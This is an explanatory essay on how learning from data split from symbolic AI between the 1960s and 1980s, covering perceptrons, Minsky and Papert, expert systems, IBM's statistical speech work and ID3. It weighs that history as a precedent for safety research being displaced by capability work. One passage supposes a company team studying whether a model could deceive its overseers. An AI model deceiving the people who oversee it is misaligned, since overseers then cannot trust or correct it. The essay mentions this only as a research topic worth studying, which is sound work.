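# The 1980s split between AI and machine learning as a precedent for the displacement of safety research

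## The claimed precedent and its main terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program gets better at a task by working through data, without a programmer specifying what to do in each case. Many people now use the two names interchangeably, because the best-known AI systems all learn from data. For some decades, though, few AI researchers worked on learning from data, and much of the work on it took place in other departments under other names.

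Reference works commonly explain the split as follows. In the early years, some AI researchers wanted machines to learn from data, and they tried symbolic methods, simple neural networks and probabilistic reasoning. A growing emphasis on logic and hand-written knowledge then separated AI from machine learning. By 1980, expert systems dominated AI and statistics was out of favour. Some symbolic research on learning continued within AI, while statistical research continued outside it, in pattern recognition and information retrieval, and people from other disciplines kept working on neural networks. In the 1990s, machine learning reorganised as a separate field and began to flourish. It had shifted its goal from achieving artificial intelligence to tackling solvable, practical problems, and it increasingly took its methods from statistics and probability theory.

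This account relies on two works. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, became the standard undergraduate textbook and is the source for the claims that early probabilistic systems had problems and that statistical work left AI. The claims that expert systems were dominant by 1980 and that the goal changed in the 1990s come from Langley's five-page journal article, *The changing science of machine learning* (2011).

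The account contains two events, about twenty years apart. In the first, the separation, pattern recognition and neural network research parted from AI in the 1960s and 1970s. In the second, the reorientation, machine learning shifted its goals and methods towards measured predictive performance from the late 1980s through the 1990s. Different people lost something in each event, which matters a good deal for any lesson drawn from the account. Some people want to draw one for AI safety research, which now has to find its place in a field that mostly rewards stronger and more profitable systems.

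### Rules and data

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions from if-then rules that its builders took down from human experts. Edward Shortliffe's MYCIN, a Stanford program of the early 1970s, worked in this way to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and to recommend antibiotics. A toy version for a car repair garage needs only two rules:

- IF the headlights are dim AND the engine turns over slowly, THEN the battery is weak.
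- IF the battery is weak AND the battery is more than five years old, THEN replace the battery.

Expert systems were one product of symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. Suppose a mechanic tells such a system that a car's lights are dim, its engine is slow and its battery is six years old. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules, finds that the conditions for a weak battery hold and adds "the battery is weak" to its store of facts. That fact and the battery's age meet the conditions for replacement, so the program recommends a new battery. It can print the rules it used, so a person can inspect every step. But all its knowledge came from interviews with mechanics. If the rule sets the cutoff at five years, the program makes no recommendation for a battery that is four years and eleven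 months old until a person edits the rule. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes expert systems as hard coded, with little room for adapting to new information.

Statistical learning starts from the garage's records instead. Say the garage has notes on 2,000 cars that would not start. For each car they give the dimness of the lights ($x_1$, from 0 to 1), the slowness of the engine ($x_2$, on the same scale), the age of the battery in years ($x_3$), and whether a new battery cured the fault. A simple model turns the three measurements into a probability that a new battery will help:

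$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

A fitting procedure, not a mechanic, sets the model's parameters $b$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. It begins with arbitrary values, compares the model's probabilities with what happened to the 2,000 cars, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. If it ends at $b = -3$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1.5$ and $w_3 = 0.3$, then a car with dimness 0.8, slowness 0.6 and a six-year-old battery gets a probability of about 0.79. The same symptoms with a one-year-old battery give 0.45. The builders then test the model on cars left out of the fitting, because they want good predictions for new cases. A neural network is a larger model of the same general kind, in which many small formulas feed their results into one another.

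The appeal of learning from examples is partly economic. Domingos writes in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that it is often feasible and cost-effective where programming by hand is not. In the podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell sums up the history as fifty years of trying to write intelligent programs by hand, followed by the discovery, about a decade ago, that training them was much easier and worked much better.

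Learning can also be symbolic rather than statistical. A program could go through the same 2,000 records and produce the rule "if the battery is more than four years old and the lights are dim, replace it." Symbolic learning programs learn rules, decision trees or other explicit structures from examples or prior knowledge. According to the common account, symbolic learning stayed within AI, and those who left or had never been part of it were the neural network researchers and the pattern recognition community. The latter worked largely in engineering and used statistical methods to classify signals and images.

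### Safety research and capability research

Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals people intend; interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal workings turn input into output; and risk evaluation, which tests whether a model can do dangerous things and whether it tends to. The scope of the term is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wider definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including bias and privacy violations. They also observe that people in the field often talk and act as if only catastrophes from future systems counted.

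Capability research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, so a single project can satisfy both. An important recent example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a language model on people's judgements. People mark which of two answers they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Several of the researchers who developed the technique meant it as a step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, which is a safety aim. It also made products much better. When OpenAI applied it in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *What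 just happened?* (2026), a critical history by the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo, cites that comparison and a remark by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that nobody could have built a real chatbot without the technique.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain why such overlaps are common. Users prefer smarter models, so a model trained to please its users will tend to become smarter. Similarly, a developer can raise a truthfulness score by making the model more honest or simply by making it more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gain a capabilities externality. They want safety researchers to report it alongside the safety score, so that others can see whether safety improved by more than it would have anyway. Without that check, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress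 in safety, a practice named by *Safetywashing* (2024). The post *Defining alignment research* goes further and argues that the whole distinction is confused, because "alignment" and "capabilities" primarily describe AI systems and only indirectly describe research. That is a fair warning against sorting projects into two categories, but one can still ask what a given project is for and who would pay for it.

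### Exclusion, displacement, absorption and migration

A line of research can lose its place in several ways, and people loosely describe all of them as being "pushed out". In a field called crop science, for example, most members might breed wheat for higher yields while a few study whether the soil will still be fertile in a hundred years.

Exclusion happens if leading crop scientists decide that soil is not part of their subject. Journals then return soil papers unread, departments stop hiring soil researchers, and grants for soil research end. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a boundary of this kind affects what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's results, and whom politicians and the public regard as experts.

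In displacement, a field's rewards draw its researchers toward other work, and a goal that nobody opposes loses its priority even though the researchers stay in the field. In agricultural science, for example, journals would still welcome a paper on soil, but the prizes and jobs would go to whoever raises next year's yield. A young scientist who joined the field to save the soil would end up breeding wheat.

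Absorption would look like good news at first. A fertiliser company hires the soil group, pays it well and gives it better instruments. The group keeps taking measurements, but now to set the dose printed on the bag. It can no longer choose its own questions or publish a finding that would hurt sales, and after a few years it has no separate name.

Under migration, the soil researchers move to a geology department and start their own journal. They keep their goal and their independence, but the crop scientists stop reading their work.

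Real cases mix these. According to *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, the field's redefinition pushed neural networks out of most computer science departments but did not end work on them, which amounts to exclusion and then migration. The column also describes a case of absorption on the other side of the dispute. After the market for expert systems collapsed, companies kept automating their work with hand-written rules, and in the 1990s they called the result business logic.

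### The argument and its two readings

With these terms the supposed lesson for AI safety becomes an argument in five steps:

1. AI excluded statistical learning.
2. Statistical learning regrew by turning to practical problems.
3. That turn displaced goals that it did not reward.
4. AI is now going through a similar shift, led this time by the demand for capability.
5. Therefore safety research will suffer displacement, or will survive only by changing its goals.

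The first two steps restate the common account, while the third has support from a researcher working at the time. In *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, Langley (1997) complained that his colleagues had concentrated on simple classification and simple reactive behaviour, and that machine learning had become "disconnected from AI's original goal of creating complete intelligent agents".

People who accept the fourth step can point to recent events. In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers' highest overall grade was a C+.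 *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) links the commercial race to closer work between research and product teams and to more research findings staying inside companies.

The fifth step follows from the other four only by analogy, and the analogy is ambiguous because safety research could correspond to either of two things in the history. One is statistical learning, which suffered in the separation but won in the reorientation. The other is AI's own goal of building complete intelligent agents, which lost ground in the reorientation. The two comparisons support opposite advice.

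A hypothetical team at an AI company studies whether a model could deceive the people who oversee it. The company is short of money and cares about its customer-service product. Reducing the number of false answers the product gives customers is an immediate, practical problem. It also has a benchmark, a shared task with fixed data and a score that researchers use to rank their methods.

If the team resembles the statistical learning researchers who were excluded from AI, it should take the problem. Those researchers had methods that the leaders of AI did not want, and on the common account they won their place by getting results on problems that people needed solved. A safety team that does the same keeps its posts, earns some credit with the engineers and may build tools that later help with deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend something close to this for safety research in general,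 provided the work avoids raising general capabilities. They argue that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete and tractable and draw many other researchers to it.

If the safety team resembles the goal that machine learning gave up, taking the problem is a mistake. Langley's complaint was that able people were working successfully on something else. After three years of working on false-answer scores, the team may be larger and better funded, with "safety" still in its name, but nobody at the company will be studying deception. The statistical learners could apply the same method to a new problem, but safety research is defined by its purpose, which would change with the problem.

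Ngo holds a present-day version of this second view, based on the record of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic rather than on the 1980s. He says alignment researchers at all three companies took up whatever work they could justify by its expected consequences, which he calls "pragmatic alignment", until the distinction between alignment and capability research had lost most of its meaning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a post connected with his series, charges that the community gave up clear thinking about advanced AI to conform to machine learning's way of seeing things. The example of the statistical learners suggests that safety researchers should move further into the mainstream of the field, but Ngo wants at least a few of them to become financially and socially independent of it and to admit that they do not yet know how to solve the problem.

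## How learning from data left artificial intelligence

The claim that AI excluded statistical learning rests largely on the story of one machine, the perceptron, an early neural network. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with US Navy funding. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed its rise and fall from technical papers and interviews with people on both sides of the debate.

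Rosenblatt and his sponsors announced the project in Washington in July 1958, before the machine existed. In a simulation on an IBM computer, the machine correctly identified whether a randomly placed square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

### How a perceptron learns

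The finished machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed connections ran from the sensors to the intermediate units, each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors. Training changed only the connections from the intermediate units to the outputs, which is why researchers now call it a single-layer network. An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, the output is

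$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To train the unit, a person shows it an example whose right answer $t$ is known. If the output is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the learning rule adjusts the weights and the threshold:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (t-y)\,x_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - (t-y)$$

When a unit fails to fire but should, the rule increases the weights on its active inputs and lowers its threshold. It does the reverse when the unit fires but should not. For example, a unit can learn the logical function "and", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The weights and threshold start at zero, and the rule goes through the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) repeatedly in that order. After ten corrections over five rounds, the values settle at $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$ and $\theta = 2$. The input (1,1) then gives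 3, which is above the threshold, and no other input gives more than 2.

Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights could do the task, the rule would find a correct one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, once his schoolmate in the Bronx and later his main opponent, did not believe this at first. The claim turned out to be true, and Minsky began to worry instead about tasks that no setting could do.

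The simplest is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Each of the four inputs puts a condition on the weights:

- (0,0) must give 0, so $0 \le \theta$.
- (1,0) must give 1, so $w_1 > \theta$.
- (0,1) must give 1, so $w_2 > \theta$.
- (1,1) must give 0, so $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$.

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta \geq \theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the weights and threshold define a straight line. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

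A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. The extra unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. If the direct connections have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, then (1,1) gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off, while (1,0) and (0,1) still give 1 and turn it on. J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, where he added that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between. When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule does not show which of the inner weights caused the error.

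Rosenblatt was open about the perceptron's weaknesses. It grouped images by how much they overlapped on the sensors, so it registered no similarity between a square on the left and a square on the right. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. He was most pessimistic about telling a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert spent several years on a mathematical study of these limits, *Perceptrons*, published in 1969. Their theorems concern single-layer machines in which each intermediate unit receives input from only a small part of the grid. Without some such limit the analysis would be trivial, because a single intermediate unit connected to the whole grid could do the entire task. They called the largest number of sensors feeding any one unit the perceptron's order, and asked how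 high the order had to be for a given task.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of active sensors is odd or even) only if at least one of its units sees every sensor. Exclusive-or is parity with two sensors. They also proved that to compute connectedness (whether the active sensors form a single figure), a perceptron needs at least one unit that sees a number of sensors that grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

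A related proof covers perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small circle of the grid. It uses four long figures that are identical in the middle and differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any unit to cover both. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. A perceptron that classifies the first three figures correctly must score the first one below the threshold, and each change by itself must add enough to lift the score above it. Making both changes adds both amounts, which raises the score further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The problem has the same structure as exclusive-or, with the two ends as the inputs.

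Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary computer programs handle both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot do them at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and see whether it has an odd number of dots, for example. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so Block did not count it against the perceptron that it failed where people fail. This was a good defence of the perceptron as a model of the eye and brain, but newspapers had presented it as a general learning machine, and Block's reply did little to defend that claim.

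Minsky and Papert proved nothing in *Perceptrons* about networks with several trained layers. They offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem. Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who had built neural networks, thought they had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it did nothing. He considered their results correct but largely irrelevant to the networks his group had been studying.

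### How the controversy closed

Even so, many people took a set of theorems about one layer and a guess about several as showing that neural networks in general had no future. Olazaran tries to explain how this happened in his thesis. He observes that Rosenblatt's side published answers to the book's arguments, so the arguments alone cannot have settled the dispute.

Part of his explanation is money. Marvin Denicoff, who handled grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, and most of its money went to a few laboratories committed to symbolic AI. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM,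 describes how ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competition, under a computing director who had taught at MIT and later returned there. The money also bought computers, while a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had no computer for simulations until 1964.

Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds and energy wasted on neural networks. Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. Around 1970 Congress also told the Pentagon to support only research with a direct military use. At Rosenblatt's memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague said his grants had "melted like summer snow".

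It is hard to say how much this explains. The same colleague remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which fits poorly with Denicoff's figures. Denicoff thought it was "too easy an answer" to say that more money would have brought more progress. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy, believed a bigger machine would have been pointless.

Authority also mattered, because Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led the main AI centres, and they and their students had programs that proved theorems and played games. When Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman compiled *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, they left out neural networks because progress there was "barely discernible". Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, recalled that when it gave up neural networks and asked ARPA to pay for a robot,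 the proposal took a year and a half to two years to sell, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

In 1981 Minsky said of the thousands of papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those", referring to his 1969 book with Papert. By 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert was complaining that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although by his count more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. That year he mocked the standard story in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), retelling it as a fairy tale about two sisters, neural networks and AI, one natural and one artificial. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the official history to symbolic AI's need for legitimacy as it became established. Senator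 (2026) repeats a short version of the story in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the fortieth conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), writing that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons when Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could not compute exclusive-or.

Olazaran overstates his case in one respect. He belongs to a school of sociology that treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy's end and never as its cause. But his own interviews show people leaving because their machines had stopped improving. Widrow's group worked on training several layers and, in his words, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Nils Nilsson of SRI felt that neural networks had gone about as far as his group could take them. Both groups turned to other work around 1965 or 1966, years before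 *Perceptrons* appeared. They had a technical problem that nobody at the time could solve. The sociology is most useful for explaining how the field then came to treat this unsolved problem as one that nobody needed to work on.

### Dating the separation

These departures place the break in the mid-1960s, and other evidence supports that date. In 1983 Newell recalled the early 1960s as one big, chaotic scientific gathering in which everyone working on mechanical thought knew everyone else's work. He judged that the sorting into separate camps was "essentially complete by 1965". In 1968 Minsky wrote that he and his colleagues had "agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until they better understood how to represent and use it. This postponed work on every kind of learning, not just perceptrons. In 1973 the organisers of the field's biennial conference decided to stop accepting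 papers on pattern recognition.

*On Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986), the opening editorial of the journal *Machine Learning*, gives the same order of events. Langley writes that early AI paid considerable attention to learning, but as pattern recognition and AI "developed separate identities", learning went with pattern recognition, and AI concentrated on representation and performance. He does not mention expert systems as a cause, and they are unlikely to have been one, because the boom in them came later.

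The major AI textbooks of the late 1970s and the 1980s dealt entirely with symbolic methods, Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, for years the most widely used, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences. Of the many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, she wrote, "none of them have met with any degree of success". AI and pattern recognition had been less sharply separated ten years earlier. Haigh's list of seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977 includes one on pattern recognition, by Richard Duda and Peter Hart of SRI.

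### Was there anyone to expel?

According to Haigh's summary in Communications of the ACM, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek argues that many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s already saw themselves as working on pattern recognition or machine learning, and that they were always a largely distinct community. He therefore rejects the idea that a single field threw out one of its parts. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces the origins of machine learning to that community's attempts to build machines that imitated human judgement by learning from examples. In a public lecture, *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2021) cites Newell's 1982 remark that by 1955 the machine learning researchers had already splintered off from the people who became the AI community.

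If researchers working on learning from data did leave AI, they left before the name was in general use, when there was no established field to expel them from. *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995* (Mendon-Plasek, 2022) describes several separate groups that traded ideas with one another but developed their methods mostly outside symbolic AI until the late 1980s. On this view, learning from data entered AI late, contrary to the common account that it left early.

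For pattern recognition, the objection is largely right, and it corrects a habit of reading the history from the perspective of MIT and Stanford. But it does not fully rule out an exclusion. Newell gave two dates, 1955 and 1965, and with the second he described people attending the same conferences in between. *Computers and Thought* included two papers on pattern recognition. The 1973 conference rule would have been unnecessary if nobody had been submitting such papers. Mendon-Plasek himself finds that in the 1960s the pattern recognition community could not say what made it a separate discipline, which suggests the boundary was still open to dispute.

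The objection is weakest for neural networks. Rosenblatt and Minsky argued at the same events and sought funding for the same general purpose. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which gave AI its name, listed neural networks among its topics. AI textbooks omitted them twenty years later, so the field had dropped a subject it began with.

### The expert systems boom and bust

AI prospered without learning from data. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The big money came in the 1980s, with expert systems. The best known was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. It began with 480 rules. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

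Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million computing programme centred on AI in 1981, and the American and British governments responded with their own. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and new companies such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group sold the tools. Hart, who had moved from pattern recognition to robots and then to expert systems, remembered about one new firm appearing each week. In 1983 he and Duda, who had worked on SRI's neural network project, started their own firm.

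At AAAI's 1984 meeting, during the height of the AI boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. His worst case was a collapse in which the start-ups failed, the big companies lost interest and researchers hurried to rename their projects. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop et al., 1985) records the discussion.

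Much of this happened. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. Customers who bought them to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Cheap general-purpose workstations overtook the special computers on which many expert systems ran, and at the end of 1987 the Pentagon gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving military vehicle. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low point around 1999. None of the four tool companies exists today. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blogger who had worked with AI vendors recalls that the expert systems business never became very large and attracted more attention than it deserved.

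The separation was already some fifteen years old when the boom began, but the boom made it harder to undo. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, and AI was becoming a standard part of the course. Far more students therefore learned AI from books like Winston's and Rich's than had ever followed the quarrel between Minsky and Rosenblatt. Companies also paid well for people who could write rules, but not for those who could train networks.

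But the boom in expert systems also worked against the exclusion of learning from AI. Interviewing experts and writing down what they knew was the most expensive part of building a system, so researchers had a practical reason to want programs that could acquire knowledge on their own. AAAI's 1987 conference grouped papers on machine learning with papers on acquiring knowledge for expert systems.

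### Where the work continued

Widrow took his learning method into electrical engineering. His group used it in antennas that automatically reduced their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories applied the same approach to telephone lines, where it cancelled echoes and let modems adjust to each line. Widrow called the modem's filter a neural network with one neuron. Learning from data was therefore in commercial use during the years when it had supposedly failed. Widrow's collaborator on the method, Marcian Hoff, left for Intel and became known for inventing the microprocessor.

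Others went to psychology and neuroscience. James Anderson in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland worked on networks that store memories, and Stephen Grossberg on networks that learn without a teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, in Britain, studied how networks might interpret images. Europe was more hospitable to this work than America. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's research council in 1973, he gave computer models of the nervous system as much space as symbolic AI. But few people carried on, and David Rumelhart, a psychologist who later helped bring them together, remembered them as isolated from one another and nearly invisible to everyone else. Rosenblatt also kept working, on a perceptron called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

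The most consequential work took place at IBM, where Fred Jelinek led a group on speech recognition from the 1970s. AI researchers generally believed that a program needed knowledge of grammar and of the world to make sense of a sentence. Jelinek's group used statistics instead. Given a recording $A$, a recogniser of this kind looks for the sequence of words $W$ that makes the following product as large as possible:

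$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the sounds fit the words, and the second measures how likely the words are in English. A program can estimate the second without any rules of grammar, by counting how often one word follows another in a large body of text. "Write" and "right" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both. But if "please write" occurs 200 times in the text and "please right" twice, the second factor is much higher for "please write", and the program chooses it.

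The method needed a great deal of text, and little text existed in electronic form at the time. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents from its defence against antitrust suits. Jelinek joked that the system got better every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. In the late 1980s the group extended the approach to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing.

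IBM did not regard this work as AI, although ARPA had classed its own 1970s speech programme as AI. Jelinek's group had a rich employer and a commercial problem to solve, so it did not need the AI laboratories' approval, and there is no sign that it sought it.

### How much of the first premise holds

Artificial intelligence in the United States began excluding neural networks around 1963. The exclusion was mostly complete by the end of the decade and lasted into the 1980s. Neural networks lost their place in the field's collections and textbooks, and most of their chance of funding. But the leading groups had run out of ideas for training larger networks before they were shut out, and two of the three main groups left voluntarily.

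The claim that learning from data left AI is only partly true of pattern recognition. Its researchers had their own community from the start, largely in engineering, and by 1973 they had lost a venue they shared with AI researchers. Jelinek's group at IBM was never part of AI. Symbolic learning stayed in AI throughout, though it was a low priority after the mid-1960s.

When AI's leaders turned away from neural networks, the field had almost no products and depended mainly on military grants, while companies that had a use for learning from data, including Bell and IBM, were funding it. The split is therefore not an example of commercial pressure. The premise of a 1980s split is also wrong if it means that expert systems pushed statistics out.

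## Machine learning as a branch of AI in the 1980s

The community that made "machine learning" the name of a field grew up inside AI during the boom in expert systems. The term was older and had a wider meaning. Arthur Samuel of IBM applied it in the 1950s to a program that learned to play checkers by adjusting numerical weights. In the encyclopaedia article *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), it still covers three approaches: pattern recognition, artificial intelligence and adaptive control, in which controllers for aircraft or factories adjust their own settings as conditions change. Researchers in the three areas used such different vocabularies that it was often hard to tell when two groups were working on the same problem.

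Researchers in the AI branch wanted programs to learn descriptions that a person could read. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis presented a program that learned from line drawings, some of arches and some not, that an arch is two blocks that stand apart and support a roof. At Stanford, Bruce Buchanan's program learned rules for how molecules break up inside a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances from their fragments. A chemistry journal published the rules it produced for one family of steroids from fewer than a dozen measurements. Mitchell, who was Buchanan's doctoral student, considers this the first time a learning program discovered something useful enough to publish in the relevant scientific field.

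In 1980 Mitchell, Jaime Carbonell and Ryszard Michalski organised the first workshop on machine learning, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Tom Dietterich, then a student, remembers about thirty people giving about thirty completely different talks. They believed that each learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. Dietterich counted a program as failing if it returned a different expression, even one that fitted the examples equally well. "It was not a field of statistics", he told Mitchell. Researchers had no settled practice of testing programs on separate data.

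### The cost of asking experts

Machine learning had an obvious use in the AI of the time. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) wrote that interviewing a specialist usually produced a few rules per day, while a complex expert system could need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, a system with 1,000 rules would take a specialist and an interviewer more than 330 working days. Edward Feigenbaum called this the "bottleneck" problem. A program that could find the rules in past cases would remove this bottleneck.

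Researchers also had a scientific reason to return to learning. In 1986 Langley reported a growing feeling among AI researchers that they now understood enough about representing and using knowledge to take up the study of learning, which the field had postponed in the 1960s. He was also dissatisfied that expert knowledge on its own had produced successful applications but no very general system or theory.

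### Growing a decision tree

Mitchell and Dietterich agree that the most interesting talk in 1980 was Ross Quinlan's. Quinlan had sat in on a course by the British AI researcher Donald Michie while on sabbatical at Stanford. Michie challenged the class to predict the outcome of a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan remembered the decision trees that his doctoral supervisor, a psychologist, had worked with about fifteen years earlier, and he wrote a program called ID3 that builds them from examples.

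Quinlan's illustration has fourteen Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unnamed activity and five not. Four attributes describe each morning: the outlook, the temperature, the humidity and whether it is windy. ID3 has to decide which attribute to ask about first. It measures how mixed a group of $p$ suitable and $n$ unsuitable mornings is with the formula

$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

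The result is in bits. It is 0 if all the mornings are of one kind and 1 if they divide equally. For all fourteen mornings, $I(9,5) = 0.940$. Asking about the outlook divides them into three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | $I(p,n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average, weighted by the size of each group, is

$$\tfrac{5}{14}(0.971) + \tfrac{4}{14}(0) + \tfrac{5}{14}(0.971) = 0.694$$

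Knowing the outlook therefore removes 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits of uncertainty, which Quinlan calls the information gain. The gain is 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts the outlook at the top of the tree. It then repeats the calculation within each group. Overcast mornings need no further test. Sunny mornings are suitable if the humidity is normal, and rainy ones if there is no wind. The finished tree does not use temperature, and anyone can read it as a few if-then rules for an expert system.

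By 1986 Quinlan was testing his trees on cases he had not used to build them. In one chess task, trees built from a random fifth of 715 distinct cases classified more than 84% of the others correctly. Real records contain mistakes, however, and ID3 would grow extra branches to account for them. Even a completely random attribute usually appears to give some gain, by chance. Quinlan used a standard statistical test, chi-square, to stop the program from branching on an attribute unless the test rejected chance as the explanation with high confidence, such as 99%. In another experiment, a perfectly correct tree built from clean data did worse on data with many errors than an imperfect tree built from data with similar errors.

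ID3 produced symbolic output, but it relied on counting frequencies and, in its later form, on a statistical test. Companies soon sold programs descended from it. Westinghouse credited one of these programs with raising revenue at its nuclear fuel business by more than $10 million a year, according to a trade journal letter that Quinlan cites.

### Learning from one example

Explanation-based learning needs only a single example, because the program starts with a good deal of knowledge about the subject. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, show how it could learn when one object can safely go on top of another. They supply a definition, under which stacking is safe if the lower object is not fragile or if the upper object is lighter. They also supply some general knowledge:

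- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An end table weighs 5 units unless there is other information.

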